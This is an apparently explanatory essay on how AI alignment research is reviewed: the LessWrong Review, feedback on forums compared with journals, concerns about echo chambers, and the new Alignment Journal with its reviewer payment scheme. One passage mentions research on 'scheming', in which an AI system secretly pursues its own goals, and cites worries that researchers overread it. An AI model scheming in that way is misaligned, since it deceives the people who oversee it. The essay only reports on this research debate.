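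Shah replied that people already knew the work was controversial. He wrote detailed reviews, but mostly of papers, and he sent them privately to the authors. Making them public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. This is a serious problem for a public review run by volunteers, because the people best able to criticise a paper can help its author with less work in private, where other readers learn nothing from the criticism.

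Arnold then suggested that a detailed review may be most useful soon after publication, and a broad one a year or two later. He still wanted someone to have checked the details before a post entered a permanent collection, though in some cases reviewers had already done this in a private document before publication. If he is right about timing, a yearly review of old posts is better suited to selecting work than to finding its errors.

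Later Reviews mostly support Shah's prediction. In January 2026, Arnold announced in *Deeper Reviews for the top 15 of the 2024 Review* that he was extending the discussion phase because he thought the leading posts needed more thorough evaluation than they were getting. He asked for critical reviews in particular. The organiser who published the final results said few reviews had influenced his vote, whereas Pace had written after the first Review that several substantially changed his mind.

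Some reviews find errors. One reviewer of a 2024 post on human biological enhancement, who works on one of the techniques it describes, said the biology was largely accurate but that one claim about what scientists could already do was premature. Many others are a few lines about whether the reviewer still thinks about the post. These help select posts, but nobody could use them to correct a technical argument.

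The rules also give critics a reason not to write reviews. A post needs one review to reach the final vote, and negative reviews count, so someone who explains why a post is bad may help it advance. A commenter pointed this out under *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), the announcement of the review for 2024 posts, and suggested letting users mark reviews as critical so that these would not qualify a post for the vote.

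The organiser who wrote that announcement saw the Review as a check on ideas that had excited people when new. He thought LessWrong badly needed one, because its users can seldom test their claims by experiment, and even machine learning experiments may do little to answer the questions that motivate them. Another commenter doubted that the Review could do this, since it is meant to find good posts, with no real attempt to show that popular ones were false. This commenter proposed an "anti-review" to find posts that many people had loved but that turned out to be wrong or badly confused. In reply, someone suggested looking for high-karma posts that did poorly in the Review. But such a list would include posts that readers had merely forgotten as well as ones they had come to reject.

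Winning posts can also turn out to be wrong. In 2019 Arnold hoped future Reviews might reconsider earlier winners if the field had something like psychology's replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. The rules for 2023 and 2024 posts don't include a step for reconsidering earlier winners.

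## Does a forum give faster and better feedback than a journal?

The LessWrong team built a forum instead of a journal because they expected it to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review. In the AI Alignment Forum's 2021 FAQ, they listed the features they were counting on: a post appears immediately, anyone can share it with a link, and many readers rate its quality. They described this "distributed rating" as a form of peer review.

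Their argument depends on four claims: forum comments arrive sooner than referees' reports, commenters examine the work at least as closely as referees do, votes and promotion bring the best work to researchers' attention, and the field loses little without a verdict that outsiders recognise. The team did not discuss the last claim in either FAQ.

### Speed

Forums give faster feedback. Authors at NeurIPS in 2021 waited more than two months for their first reviews, while a forum post can draw comments the day it goes up. Critics of the forums agree. The founders of the new alignment research journal call online distribution "extremely rapid", and Transformer credits LessWrong and the Alignment Forum with quick, detailed discussions that traditional venues seldom offer.

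Preprints also offer immediate publication, so the forum's advantage is that comments can arrive soon afterward, if anyone writes them. By 2021 the Forum averaged about 4.5 comments per post, but a few threads can account for most of the comments.

According to a critical comment on *Review AI Alignment posts*, Habryka's call for reviewers, people read a post only in its first couple of days, or perhaps its first few weeks, unless it gets a huge number of votes or the moderators feature it. If that is right, a post that gets no useful comments in its first weeks will probably never get any. A journal author waits longer, but an editor is responsible for finding someone to read the paper.

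### How closely readers examine the work

In 2021, Shimi, Collman and Perret tried writing fuller reviews of Forum posts. Their aim, as stated in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, was to find out what peer review for alignment would look like. Adam Shimi wrote that he tended to comment on posts close to his own research, or to write down ideas he had while reading, and he thought many people did the same. He contrasted this with good peer review in an established field, which in his experience could improve research dramatically.

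The three reviewers planned to review a range of posts in depth and ask authors and readers whether the reviews had helped. They hoped to develop guidelines for an official review process on the Forum. Members of the LessWrong team supported the trial, but it was unofficial.

When Shimi asked for posts to review, several authors suggested their own work that readers had overlooked. Charlie Steiner's speculative post had never received any feedback. Gordon Seidoh Worley had summarised his published paper, which set out a method for choosing between approaches to AI safety. Hardly anyone discussed the method, and he couldn't tell whether readers disagreed with it or found it too obvious to mention. Another author had co-written a post explaining why quantum computing was not a promising route to alignment, but readers asked why the authors thought it was useful.

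These cases show that a forum can leave an author knowing less than a rejection would, since even a poor referee's report usually gives some reason for the verdict. We can't tell from them how common the problem is, because Shimi had invited authors to put forward posts they wanted feedback on.

The reviewers examined *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo considered what a trillion times more computing power would make possible. He had told Shimi it was his most important post on when advanced AI might arrive and that it had drawn less feedback than he expected. The review attracted 21 comments, so it at least revived discussion of the post.

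One commenter objected to reviewing posts in public without the authors' permission. The commenter wrote that academic reviews are usually private, while an author's friends would read these, and that people who used the forum to try out rough ideas might stop posting them. One of the reviewers replied that peer review should not be private, and that anyone publishing on an open research forum would value a thoughtful review. He agreed that the reviewers should notify authors first, and said they had chosen the first two posts by asking people what they wanted reviewed.

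John Wentworth had already suggested a way to protect rough drafts. Authors would ask for a hostile review once they were confident in an idea, and readers would give more weight to posts that survived. He offered five of his own posts for review and said he would accept "this seems true but not useful" as a valid objection. Shimi also had in mind a review that authors could request for polished work, with a tag for posts that passed. Any such scheme has the weakness Farquhar pointed out, which is that authors will ask for less criticism than they need.

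The trial did not lead to an official process. Almost two years later, Habryka was still looking for a way to review alignment research, and Shah still doubted that forum reviewers would engage with the details. Another commenter on Habryka's call thought that people on the two sites mostly discussed whether research was worth doing and rarely whether its methods were sound.

The journal's founders similarly write that online work often lacks deep expert review unless it is among the most popular, partly because academic institutions give experts no credit for informal reviewing. The founders are promoting an alternative, but the authors who answered Shimi were not, and they described much the same problem. Forum feedback may therefore be more comprehensive than a journal's for a few famous posts, where dozens of people with different views look for faults. For an ordinary post, a journal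 or conference at least guarantees that someone will be asked to read it, though reviewers caught only one planted flaw in 79 conference reviews, which suggests that this guarantee is less useful than it sounds.

### Whether votes find the best work

The commenter who complained about short attention spans thought LessWrong was probably worse for safety research, on the whole, than academic publishing. The commenter suspected that many users vote on a post before reading past its title, so many votes reflect a first reaction. Citations accumulate slowly as other researchers find a paper useful, so they are a better guide to what is worth reading.

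The commenter also complained that people on the two sites often propose new theories without citing any earlier work, which would be unthinkable in a physics or computer science paper. The commenter added that nobody expects established researchers to review newcomers' work, and that comments tend to pick on a small point and lose sight of the whole. The commenter thought the Forum's selectiveness reinforced an existing "echo chamber" on LessWrong, but admitted that personal experience had influenced this view, having written posts that seemed as good as much of the Forum's content but did not get in.

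As a remedy, the commenter proposed ignoring karma on the Forum altogether. Researchers would instead rate posts in structured reviews, and the site would rank posts by these ratings and by how often other posts linked to them. Since busy researchers would need about a week or more to write a review, good work would reach the front page slowly and stay there longer. The commenter was willing to give up some of the speed that had attracted the founders to a forum.

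Part of this plan came from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who had proposed letting readers follow the papers that particular reviewers or groups approve. Farquhar had helped try to build a similar feature into OpenReview, a website that many conferences use for peer review. He said the design became too complex for the limited engineering time available.

Citations take time to accumulate, which weakens the case for them. Cortes and Lawrence counted them seven years after their conference, far too late to help someone choose what to read about current AI models. But the complaint about early votes has some support from the LessWrong Review, where scores given a year or more later matched the original karma only loosely. Kokotajlo suggested a more modest use for karma, advising Shimi to review the highest-scoring posts first because a flaw matters more in a post that many people like.

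The complaint about missing references also has support from outside the forums. Transformer reports that academics who study language technology were frustrated with newcomers to one branch of interpretability research, who did not engage with mainstream academic venues and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Votes cannot correct this if the voters do not know the older literature either.

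"Echo chamber" is a less convincing description, at least if it means that everyone agrees. Shah wrote in the same discussion that only small groups of alignment researchers would agree on which work is valuable, and guessed that he had spent about six months debating such questions. Another participant said that a published series of debates with MIRI researchers had changed many readers' minds, but not the debaters'.

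Farquhar described a more plausible danger, that researchers form cliques that are pleased with their own work and do not engage with other people's concerns. A voting system can make this worse, because a post needs only one enthusiastic clique to do well.

One commenter answered calls for more reviewing with links to five articles blaming peer review for many of science's problems, then admitted to having searched for articles that said so. The articles were a reminder that copying academic practice would bring its faults too, but they were not evidence that votes select better than peer review does.

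### What the field loses without certification

Researchers working on the same problem can do without certification if they can judge one another's work. Certification matters more when their conclusions reach people who can't judge the work themselves. A group of academics who studied the culture of AI safety described how conclusions reach such people. They analysed four kinds of activity: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

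The academics concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, or shared its concern with threats to humanity's survival. The academics argued that recruitment and research strengthen each other. They imagined a student who finds the forums through a university club, takes a job at an AI company because of discussions there, and then uses the forums to learn how to make AI models safer. As such people move into companies, universities and policy organisations, they spread the community's ideas.

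The academics did not test whether research on the forums is less accurate than peer-reviewed work. Their study does explain that the lack of certification could matter to the public because journalists and officials already rely on this research. When someone linked the paper on LessWrong, commenters discussed how hard its abstract was to read but did not address its argument.

An article in Transformer in late 2025 made a more direct charge of insularity. It describes a small community concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, whose members often live with, date and fund one another, and argues that people in such a setting may mistake groupthink for truth. It also quotes researchers who worry that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of ape language research fifty years ago. Their concern is that people who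 already fear rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

The publication discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has also given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Because the publication depends on one of the field's largest donors, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the field's faults.

Peer review would fix only part of this. Researchers would still share houses and funders, and an editor who wanted alignment experts would have to recruit many from the same circle. The article also suggests that peer review and credentials earn scientists public trust, citing a survey in which most Americans were confident that scientists act in the public interest. But that result does not show how much of the trust comes from peer review.

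The best defence of the forums is that their debates are public. Anyone can read a post and answer it on LessWrong, whereas a referee's report is usually confidential. Criticism of the forums also appears there, including complaints by Hase and Krueger and the echo-chamber critique. Habryka replied publicly to Hase and to the critique.

This openness is most useful to people who can follow the argument. A journalist who finds a post with forty comments still has to decide who is right. Experts from other fields could help, but the site's reputation puts some of them off, so the forums can receive too little outside criticism even though they are open to it. Krueger wrote on LessWrong that unsupported claims there led some established academics to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the point where people know little and feel most confident.

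### A journal from within the field

In the discussion of Habryka's call for reviews, Farquhar sketched a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within a week, and send authors their first reviews within two. Another participant had heard several such plans, but the people behind them had mostly been too busy to carry them out. The echo-chamber critique's author wanted to pay reviewers on LessWrong instead, because a separate journal would divide readers' attention.

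People involved in ILIAD, a series of alignment conferences, tried a smaller version first. According to *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), they wanted a publication to connect the Alignment Forum with academia, and the first issue contained nine workshop papers. For the second issue, they offered reviewers $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slow to answer follow-up questions.

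In early 2026, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal, which builds on this experiment. They hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, and expected to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers. Their proposed payment for one review was

*q*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*s* dollars,

where *p* is the number of pages without appendices and *w* is the number of weeks before a four-week deadline. The multiplier *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and *s* is 1 if the reviewer also writes a public summary and 0 if not.

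For a 30-page paper, an ordinary review delivered on the deadline would earn $700. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would earn $1,400, plus $200 for speed and $300 for writing the summary, for a total of $1,900. The founders called this schedule a starting point and recognised that it could go wrong. For example, reviewers might dispute an editor's view of their work or stop seeing reviewing as a service to the field. Some government employees and foreign students could not accept the money.

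The public summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract", tells readers what a paper contributes and what its weaknesses are. In the ILIAD trial, Daniel Herrmann wrote one for a paper on decision theory. He warned that the theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers looking for new mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic, but explained why the paper's concepts could still be useful. Shah had given a good reason to want such a summary when he said he found it much easier to decide how far to trust a paper if someone else had checked the details and pointed out where the evidence was stronger or weaker than it seemed. But $300 may not cover the extra work he expected a public review to take.

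Readers will see these summaries only for accepted papers. If authors and reviewers cannot agree on the wording, the authors may withdraw the paper, and the journal will publish nothing. Reviews of a rejected paper also stay private by default, although its authors may release them and reviewers may post their own comments elsewhere. A flawed forum post, by contrast, can stay online with critics' objections underneath.

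The Alignment Journal's eight senior editors include Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of safe agents, and professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Its seven advisers include Paul Christiano and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026. This mix should make the journal's judgements easier for academics to accept than a Forum member's decision to promote a post.

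Its scope is much narrower than the forums' and excludes much of what people post there. The editors want theorems, formal frameworks and precise conceptual arguments that would still matter if any particular AI model or benchmark disappeared. They welcome experiments that test such claims, as well as failed attempts and refutations. They expect to reject most benchmark papers, evaluations without a theoretical advance, and essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. They are also unlikely to review work on AI governance.

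The founders also plan to give reviewers a report from a specialised AI reviewing service, which costs $30 to $50 and takes about half an hour. Reviewers will probably see it only after submitting their own reports, so that it doesn't influence them. But forum authors can buy the same report before posting. As AI reviews improve, the journal's advantage will come less from finding errors and more from having named experts vouch for the work.

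MacKinlay and colleagues announced on 22 October 2026 that anyone could submit a paper to the journal. Its homepage then listed four papers under review, which needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two of the papers had none. The editors had previously accepted submissions only by invitation, so a slow start is weak evidence of how the journal will do. As of 5 December 2026, the journal does not appear to have published a paper.
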